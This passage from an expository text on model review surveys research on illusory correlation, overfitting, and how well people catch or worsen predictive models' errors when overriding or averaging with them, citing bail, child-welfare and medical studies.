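The updated list looks more sensible, and 72% of its searches contained the word "flu". Its correlation in the first wave was 0.95, but that wave was in its training data. Later, between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks and at one point more than double the CDC figure. Possible causes include alarming news coverage and changes to Google's search page, which had begun to suggest further searches and possible diagnoses. A simple projection from older CDC figures had an average error about a third lower than the search-based estimates. Combining the two sources reduced the error further, so the searches did contain signal.

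Leaving out searches about basketball and the Oscars fixed a small problem, since they would have made the estimates worse, but it also removed a clue. If a basketball search can rank in the top 100 out of 50 million, searches that simply follow the winter must be able to rank highly, and some of those will sound medical. The absurd searches happened to reveal this, which is the purpose of planting noise features. A reviewer who sees only the final list of 45 can't learn this, so it would be better to ask for the rejected features as well.

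An invented example shows how little a review of this kind may achieve. Suppose 100 features have passed a screening test, but only ten are real. The reviewer finds nine of the real features plausible, but also 54 of the 90 useless ones, because whoever collected the data had already left out most of the absurd possibilities. The reviewer removes the other 37 features, only one of which is real. Of the 63 that remain, 54 are useless, so the share of real features has risen only from 10% to 14%. A feature's plausibility is therefore a weak reason to trust it, even though implausibility can be a fairly good reason to doubt it.

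### Seeing relations that are not there

The reviewer in this example at least judged the features without claiming to see support for them in the data. When people look at data themselves, they often find the pattern they expected. Psychologists call this illusory correlation, where a person reports a relation that is absent, weaker than they say, or in the opposite direction.

In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed that clinicians can believe in uninformative signs. They studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws people and a clinician infers personality traits from the drawings. *Test results are what you think they are* (online 2013), a chapter by the Chapmans, cites a survey that ranked the test among the two most widely used psychological tests. Many studies had already found that the signs clinicians looked for did not work. But *Illusory Correlation*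 (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% of the clinicians the Chapmans asked said that unusual eyes indicated a suspicious person, and 82% said that a large head indicated intelligence.

The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings was related to any trait. The students still reported the same relations as the clinicians, including the one between eyes and suspicion. The Chapmans found the same thing in 1969 with the Rorschach inkblot test, using signs that clinicians associated with homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder.

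*Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) reports that the illusion was just as strong when the students had more time, whether they looked through the drawings on three consecutive days or could study each drawing for as long as they liked.

King and Koehler ran a similar experiment with handwriting, which some employers use to judge applicants. They gave 78 students a book of 40 handwriting samples, each with a made-up personality profile, and warned them that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing. After 15 minutes with the book, the students judged how each feature related to each trait. Half of the students got a version with every personality score reversed. The average judgements from the two versions had a correlation of 0.83, but it should have been zero or below if the students had based their judgements on the data.

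Another group of 80 students, who knew nothing of the experiment, had rated how similar in meaning the words for the features and traits were. These ratings explained 47% of the variation in the average judgements, while the actual correlations in each book explained almost none. For example, students thought that people with fast handwriting were impulsive, and "fast" and "impulsive" are similar in meaning.

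In a second experiment, King and Koehler built nearly perfect correlations between handwriting and personality into the data. Some students saw data in which large handwriting went with egotism, as handwriting analysts claim, and others saw data in which it went with modesty. Even with patterns this strong, the students' judgements leaned towards the analysts' claims after King and Koehler controlled for the actual correlations.

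Watts and colleagues attribute part of the effect to which cases people notice and remember. Suppose 20 of a lender's 100 borrowers who had recently moved house defaulted, as did 80 of the 400 who had not moved. The default rate is 20% in both groups. A loan officer who believes that movers are unreliable may remember the 20 movers who defaulted and take them as proof. To tell whether movers default more often, the officer also needs to know how many movers repaid, and how many of the other borrowers defaulted and how many repaid.

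Expectations can contain real knowledge, and somebody with only 40 noisy cases is often right to give them weight. A doctor who believes that smoking harms the lungs shouldn't abandon that belief because of one odd sample. But the participants in these experiments were supposed to report what the data showed, and their expectations came largely from the meanings of words. A model reviewer may have expectations about a feature that come from real knowledge and others that come from the meanings of words, and the two kinds probably feel much the same.

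### Training and agreement

One study suggests that training can make people more likely to see relations that don't exist. In this 1976 study, which Watts and colleagues describe, Dowling and Graham paired scales from a widely used personality questionnaire with statements about behaviour. None of the statements appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates reported relations for six of the ten statements. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine, presumably because the course had led them to expect more relations. Both groups were students, so the study doesn't show what effect decades of practice with good feedback would have.

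In *Seek and Ye Shall Find*, Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1996) gave expert clinicians sets of psychological test results and suggested that the patient had either borderline or paranoid personality disorder. The suggestion came from a background story in one study and from the instructions in the other. The clinicians tended to see the suggested disorder in the results. A model reviewer who already knows that the analyst considers a feature important is in a similar position.

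A second reviewer will not necessarily catch a feature that fits only noise. King and Koehler cite a review in which handwriting analysts' interpretations had an average correlation of 0.42 with each other, while those of lay people reached 0.30. Yet a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found a correlation of only 0.12 between personality and inferences from handwriting with a fixed text, and even that may be too high because the meta-analysis included weak studies. People can agree because they share an association between words, so two reviewers who both find a feature convincing provide less evidence than two independent datasets.

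### Whether explanations help

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do better when they can see more of how a model works. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's features and their weights along with its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions.

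Participants who saw a model with few features and visible weights were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to take in. The experiments show that making a model easier to follow does not necessarily make its errors easier to catch. The participants were lay people doing case review, so the results may not apply to an expert with a week to study the weights.

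Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a task closer to model review in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading signals in images, trained models that relied on them, and tested whether common explanation methods would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods included maps of the most influential parts of an image and lists of the most influential training cases. These methods were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur in the background. The maps could also make a model appear to rely on a misleading signal when it did not.

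An image model has no readable list of features, so this result applies only partly to a loan model. The planted signals were also shortcuts, not noise. But noise should be harder to find by looking at explanations, because someone who suspects a shortcut can look for its cause, such as the marker on an X-ray, and a coincidence has none. The discovery of the asthma rule doesn't contradict this, because asthma was on a readable list, its weight went against strong medical knowledge, and the pattern was real.

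### Overfitting without a machine

People can also overfit when they build a rule from past cases. Ayres and Listokin argue in *Legal Overfitting* (2026) that judges and lawyers do this with precedents. A lawyer who wants to predict a ruling looks for a rule that fits the earlier cases. But court decisions contain some noise, so a rule that explains every past outcome may give weight to facts that had nothing to do with the decisions.

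Suppose there are eight precedents, and each opinion mentions the presence or absence of 100 irrelevant facts. If these facts are independent and each is as likely to be present as absent, any one of them has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly separating the wins from the losses, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 54%. Combinations of two facts offer thousands more possibilities. A skilled lawyer should therefore have little trouble finding a distinction that reconciles all eight cases and probably sounds like a plausible legal rule, even if coin flips had decided the outcomes.

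Ayres and Listokin propose that judges borrow methods from machine learning, such as deriving a rule from some precedents and checking whether it predicts the others. They illustrate overfitting with a decision tree for fair use, the defence in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

This argument is more an analogy than a measurement of how often judges overfit, and the analogy has limits. A judge may be bound by a precedent that a statistician would attribute to noise. A distinction that began as an accident can also become real once later courts follow it, which doesn't happen with a coincidence in blood pressure readings. Still, the argument is relevant to model review because a reviewer who explains each odd weight separately is also fitting a story to noisy results, usually with no held-out cases to test it on.

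### Writing expectations down first

The experiments above mostly concern people who interpret data after seeing them. In a stricter form of review, the expert writes down whether each weight should be positive, negative or close to zero before anyone fits the model. A program later compares these expectations with the fitted weights.

In the loan example, a positive weight on years at address seems reasonable because people who stay put may have stable lives. A negative weight also seems reasonable because some people stay put when they can't afford to move. A reviewer who sees the weight first can accept either sign, so the review would never reject the feature. If the feature is useless, an expert who commits to a positive sign before seeing the weight will be wrong half the time.

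One correctly predicted sign is therefore weak evidence, but a longer list of correct predictions can be stronger evidence. If an expert predicts the signs of ten useless, independent features, all ten predictions will be correct by chance only once in 1,024 times. This check applies to the list as a whole and doesn't identify which features are real.

The expectations can also go into the fitting, by setting a weight to zero whenever the data give it the wrong sign. With the same set-up as in the earlier comparison of ridge and lasso (100 cases, uncorrelated features and a noise variance of 1), the average squared error in a single weight is:

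| Size of true weight | No expectation | Expert has the right sign | Expert has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0076 | 0.0124 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |

For useless features, the constraint halves the error whichever sign the expert chose, because it removes half of the fitted noise. For weak real features, it helps if the expert is right more than half of the time. For strong ones, it doesn't help, and it does great damage if the expert is wrong. But a true weight of 0.5 is five standard errors from zero here, so the data would clearly contradict an expert who chose the wrong sign. It makes sense to investigate such a conflict instead of letting the program delete the weight. The asthma rule would have produced this kind of conflict.

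Correlated features make the signs of coefficients harder to predict. Total debt on its own may be associated with more defaults, but its coefficient may have the opposite sign once the model includes debt as a share of income, because people whose debts are large but a small share of their income tend to be rich. The expert has to say how the prediction should change with one feature when the others stay the same, which is a less familiar question.

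The evidence for this kind of review is mostly indirect. The success of Dawes's equal-weight models, for which an expert supplies only the features and their signs, suggests that expectations about direction often contain real knowledge. Other evidence suggests that people should not judge correlations by eye. Doherty's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) summarises a 1992 experiment by Billman, Bornstein and Richards, in which 48 students saw two sets of 15 pairs of values and chose the set they thought had the stronger correlation. One set had a correlation of zero and the other of 0.5 or −0.5. The students were right 60% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time and a program would always be right. Their prior beliefs shifted their answers, and they did best, at 73%, when they had expected no relation.

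The clinicians in the study by Ben-Shakhar and colleagues had an expectation before they saw the results, and it distorted what they saw. Writing an expectation down doesn't make its author impartial, but it helps because someone else, or a program, can check it against a number.

For the check to work, the expectation must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Before the 2009 pandemic, Google's engineers had no out-of-season outbreak on which to test Flu Trends. Cook and colleagues write that they expected it to detect a new virus with the same symptoms as seasonal flu, as long as people kept searching for similar terms. When the estimates went wrong in 2009, one explanation was that people had changed what they searched for, so the expectation had not strictly failed. A prediction that the correlation would stay above 0.8 in any outbreak, whatever people searched for, would have been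 proved wrong by August.

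## What happens when people may override a model

The simplest way to add human judgement to a model is to show a person the model's recommendation and let them decide. Researchers have studied whether overrides do more good than harm in many experiments and a few studies of real decisions.

### Pooled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

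The experiments gave 370 comparisons on many scales. Vaccaro and colleagues converted them to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is a loss of 2.3 percentage points.

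The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
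| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Under the break-even condition, reviewers improve on this AI's accuracy only if they correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overturn its correct answers. In the bird task, people got 17 more cases in 100 right than the AI, which had made 27 errors, so they must have corrected at least 63% of those errors. In the hotel review task, they got four fewer cases in 100 right, so they must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the case for review is weaker when an organisation adopts a model because it predicts better than its staff, which is often the reason.

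Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but results varied a great deal between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues did not separate experiments by the cause of the AI's errors, so the average is not specific to overfitting. Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is also slightly unfair to the combination, because when their two scores are close, the higher one is often partly luck. That can't explain why the combination did well when people were stronger than the AI and badly when the AI was stronger.

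Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same group's newer, automated meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again finds that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The confidence interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, so this doesn't show that the problem has grown. *AutoAnalysis* has 1,955 comparisons with people working alone but only 171 that also measured the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of this research whether the person added anything to the AI.

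*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception. People decided how much stock to order after seeing advice from a language model, which had seen a conventional ordering algorithm's advice. Their average score was about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, in which either the language model or a person decided with the algorithm's advice. The experiment covered only three demand scenarios.

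### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges making real bail decisions, who had more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. The judges worked in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. In each of the 37,855 cases, the judge saw a risk score based on features such as age and past arrests. The scores led to recommendations to detain about 16% of defendants and release the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. (These numbers come from the working paper. The 2025 journal version has the same main result.)

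By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ended. That gives a clear measure of success, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues got around this with the help of the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. Their method has four steps:

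1. Take all defendants with a score at or below some cut-off. An algorithm with that cut-off would release all of them, but each judge releases only some.
2. For each judge, compare the share released with the misconduct rate among those released, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80% see 15% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 14%, the estimate for releasing everyone is 13%.
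3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm doesn't count as less accurate.

After allowing for chance variation, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

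That last estimate follows from two other figures, although it sounds absurd. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. The judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. The 9% is very uncertain, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. The 69% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

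The estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm is firmer. Its standard error is six percentage points, and it stayed at 87% or more when Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge. The result was also similar when they counted only missed court dates or only violent crimes, so the judges were probably not just trying to prevent one kind of misconduct. But the estimate relies on the rota assigning judges at random. Without using that random assignment, the researchers could only have said that the share was between 0% and 98%.

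To see what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. They defined "better" generously, including every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's on average, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference, because judges' performance in the first half of the period predicted their performance in the second half fairly well.

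The better judges did not override less often than the weaker judges, and they had no more experience. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic mattered. Both groups treated the features in the score almost identically. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions from those features alone. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The two groups must therefore have differed in how they used information other than those features.

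Some of the differences are visible in the records. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which police had arrested another defendant for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race, but only 28 of the judges answered, so the result is only suggestive.

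The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included facts the score did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. So the better judges' success did not come from observing the defendant at length. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding some of the report's extra facts to the score.

The errors in this study were the score's actual errors, not planted ones. Its developers had kept features that were statistically significant, a method that can include features that only reflect noise. But the score predicted misconduct among released defendants nearly as well as an ensemble of boosted trees, and the study doesn't measure how much of the score's error came from overfitting.

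### Scores corrupted by a technical fault

The best evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors in real work comes from a hotline for child abuse and neglect. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its call workers risk scores from 1 to 20 for reports. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the reports with the highest risk that authorities would remove a child.

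The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of a family's real history, so the model had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, compared with around 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often. The workers seem to have had good reasons, because social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations of underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the other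 investigations.

Workers were less successful at correcting overestimates than underestimates. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. For scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

(Other professionals also catch some kinds of error more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations with clerical mistakes in them. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but they were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.)

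The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the score. They would have produced the same pattern by giving it little weight and relying mostly on the call and the family's records. They did give the tool some weight, though, because the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the launch. Most of the scoring errors were also small, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction.

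De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still find the correct history in the administrative records and had learned to do the job without a score. Both conditions might disappear if a new generation of workers never makes decisions without the tool.

The fault was in the inputs, so we can learn only a limited amount from the study about overfitting. When the model counted zero past investigations and the file listed four, a worker could see the correct number in the file. If the model had instead given too much weight to past investigations because of a coincidence in its training data, the file would have matched the input. The worker could still have disagreed with the score, but would have had no document showing it was wrong.

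### Automation bias and undue distrust

People can misuse a model's advice in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces to aviation research. This bias can cause omissions, as when a loan officer overlooks obvious signs of fraud because the model didn't flag the application. It can also cause wrong actions, as when the officer follows the model's advice to refuse a good applicant despite having seen evidence that the advice was wrong.

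The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still predicts better than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle know the right answer, such as diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Even a forecasting model whose probabilities are exactly right will be "wrong" about one in ten of its 90% predictions, which gives people many occasions to lose trust in it. Findings also differ on who distrusts algorithms. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* mentions research in which non-experts preferred an algorithm's decisions but experts did not.

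*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect but left it large.

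Bad advice can make people's decisions less accurate than no advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* compared clinicians' choices of antidepressants with those of experts. Without a recommendation, 36% of the clinicians' choices were accurate. Recommendations that differed from the experts' choice reduced this to 30%. When the recommendation matched the experts' choice, accuracy was 38%, which was not significantly better than with no recommendation.

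Agreement with a wrong machine doesn't always mean automation bias, because people and machines often find the same cases difficult and make the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes a control for this. An AI suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations, and the researchers planted no errors in its suggestions. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases. In another set of consultations, the AI produced suggestions that the doctors never saw. When these were wrong, the doctors still made the same mistake in 40% of cases. Seeing the suggestions therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

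People can also follow advice for reasons other than believing it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail decisions, some made with a recommendation and some without. For borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against the advice presumably expects more blame if the release goes wrong than one who followed the advice. Warning such a judge about automation bias would not help much, because the problem is not a mistaken belief about the model.

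### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy for automation bias, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people write down their own answer before they see the machine's. This should lead them to examine the evidence themselves and make them better able to notice when the machine is wrong.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied 48 people they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each one. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and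 none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before judging, while the other half judged first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

Participants relied on the AI too little while it was good and too much after it had failed. In the first block they were right in 81% of cases, but would have been right in 90% by always agreeing with the AI, so they must have rejected at least about a tenth of its correct answers. In the last block, where all the AI's answers were wrong, they were right in 58% of cases and accepted the AI's answer in the other 42%.

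The researchers had predicted that people would do better if they judged before seeing the AI's answer, but there was no sign of this. In the last block, the people who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that difference is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

In the group that judged first, people's initial answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings can easily explain the result. They had often been right and then changed their minds. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate and blamed themselves for the disagreements.

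After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. The figure rose to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes, even though they had also mismatched the sounds and their accompanying images in the last block as an additional clue. The mismatch also makes that block harder to interpret, because it may have confused people. A working doctor would know more about the patient than these participants did, but would probably also have less time and see a more gradual decline in the AI's performance.

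People can still benefit from a good AI when they make their own judgment first. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed pictures of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. They initially disagreed with the AI 499 times and rejected its diagnosis in 104 of those cases. Their final diagnosis was right in only 32% of the cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis, compared with 96% of the cases where they accepted it.

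Experience made a difference here too. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, and junior residents in eight of 48. Each of these groups was right less than half the time. But since there were more than two possible diagnoses, the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases the doctors got wrong, so we can't conclude that always accepting its advice would have been better.

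### Patient labels that meant nothing

In the studies so far, reviewers mostly had to judge one case at a time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead gave physicians the outcomes of a series of cases, from which the physicians could have discovered that the AI's classification was worthless. The researchers recruited the physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another.

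Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels had no connection to how patients responded. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

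In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | no reason to differ |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
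| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | no reason to differ |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Believing the labels made them harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the highly sensitive patients and 17 of the less sensitive ones. If recoveries were random draws, the difference between the two recovery rates would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so one physician could have seen a misleading difference by chance. But chance can't explain why 105 physicians on average rated the drug 18 points higher for the highly sensitive group, because it would have favoured the "less sensitive" group just as often.

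The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen roughly 18 of them recover. That is strong evidence against a rating of 68 for the drug. The physicians seem to have made the same mistake as the loan officer who remembers the movers who defaulted and doesn't count everyone else.

Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to medicine, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the patients apart from the labels. Nobody had told the physicians that the classification was experimental, so deferring to it was not unreasonable at first. It is also unclear whether attributing the labels to an AI made a difference. An earlier study by the same group found a similar pattern among lay people, using labels that it did not explicitly attribute to an AI. Physicians who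 thought the AI more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others.

The labels were planted errors, but they are the closest thing in any of these studies to a feature that fits only noise. The physicians had enough data to see that the labels were useless, yet most came to believe in them. A table showing how many treated and untreated patients recovered in each group would have made the problem fairly obvious.

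### What makes an override useful

The successful overrides seem to have relied on specific facts about a case. The call workers could look up a family's real history when the score had missed it, and the better judges probably made good use of what they knew about mental illness or addiction. But the weaker judges had the same kind of report, so a reviewer also has to know which of the additional facts predict the outcome. A missing telephone number, for example, can easily look more important than it is.

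It also matters whether the reviewer is better than the model at the task as a whole. An organisation can check this before introducing review by asking its staff to judge past cases without the model's help. Job titles and years of service are a poor substitute for this test. Experience gave the bail judges no detectable advantage and only partly protected the radiologists.

The number of overrides doesn't reliably show who overrides well either. The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, although Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who made more overrides ended up with worse employees. The outcomes of past overrides are more informative, but this method needs many cases, more than a doctor who overrides a model twice a month will ever produce. The bail judges had about 600 each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still thought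 most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to say reliably which judges beat the algorithm.

None of these studies isolates errors caused by overfitting, so any conclusion about those errors is indirect. The physicians' failure with the meaningless labels suggests that people won't necessarily recognise such errors from outcomes. Overrides may still help on average if overfitting has made the model worse than its reviewers.

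The heart-sound results suggest a limit to that hope. When the AI was failing, the participants did better than it did but worse than they had done without it, and few of them noticed the failure. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice such failures than a doctor treating patients under time pressure, because they can monitor the AI's results over many cases.

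## Other ways to combine model and human judgement

In most of those studies, a person saw the model's output and then made the final decision. An organisation can instead collect the person's judgement separately and use a fixed rule to determine how much it counts. It can average the two judgements, enter the person's rating into the model as a feature, send each case to either the model or a person, or use two readers and a rule for disagreements. None of these methods helps much unless the person and the model make different mistakes.

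### Averaging independent judgements

Suppose the loan model and a loan officer each estimate an applicant's chance of repaying without seeing the other's estimate. Call their errors e₁ and e₂. Both estimates are right on average, both errors have variance σ², and the correlation between the errors is r. The average of the two estimates then has an error of (e₁ + e₂)/2, with variance

(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + r)/2

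If the errors are independent, averaging the two estimates halves the variance. When the errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, the average has 0.70 of the variance of a single estimate, and at r = 0.8 it has 0.90. These figures come from the earlier formula for averaging trees, applied to two estimates. An officer who reads the same application form as the model may well make similar errors, in which case averaging would reduce the variance only slightly.

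Averaging also can't remove noise in the outcome. Among applicants like A, that noise alone causes an average squared error of 0.21. If the model and the officer each add an independent error with a variance of 0.04, each has a total squared error of 0.25, and their average has 0.23. Measured against actual repayments, their errors would have a correlation of 0.84 because both include the same noise.

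Equal weights can make the combined judgement less accurate than the better judge alone when the other judge is much noisier. Suppose the officer's errors have a variance of 4, the model's have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is r = 0.4. The plain average has a variance of (1 + 4 + 2 × 0.4 × 2)/4 = 1.65, much higher than the model's variance of 1. The best possible weights, about 6% for the officer and 94% for the model, reduce the variance only to 0.99.

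An organisation that doesn't know these numbers has to estimate the weights from past cases, and those estimates can overfit. For two equally good judges with r = 0.4 and normally distributed errors, equal weights give a variance of 0.70. Weights estimated from five past cases give an expected variance of 0.93 on new cases, and weights estimated from ten give 0.79. Overfitting gets worse with more judges. A plain average of ten equally good judges has a variance of 0.46, but fitting a separate weight for each judge to 20 cases raises it to 0.87. Equal weights are a sensible default when the judges are about equally good and there are few cases to learn from.

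*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested averaging human and model predictions for 1,000 American defendants. Each defendant had a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and predictions from 20 online workers with little or no experience of criminal justice. The researchers averaged the workers' predictions into a human score. COMPAS was right for 65% of the defendants and the human score for 66%. The researchers then combined the two scores with a plain average, a weighted average and several larger models. Where the two scores disagreed, the combinations tended to do slightly better than either score alone, but the researchers found no way to improve the predictions significantly.

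It is also hard to know in advance whether averaging will help. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows how good their own estimates are but is unsure how good the AI's are. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors. Giving the AI some weight is certain to help only if:

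γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error)

If δ is 0.5 and 30% of the variation in the person's estimates is error, γ has to be below 0.15. Negatively correlated errors always meet the condition. But when Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by language models, the errors were positively correlated. Telling the language models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Part of the correlation may come from noise in the events, which every forecaster misses.

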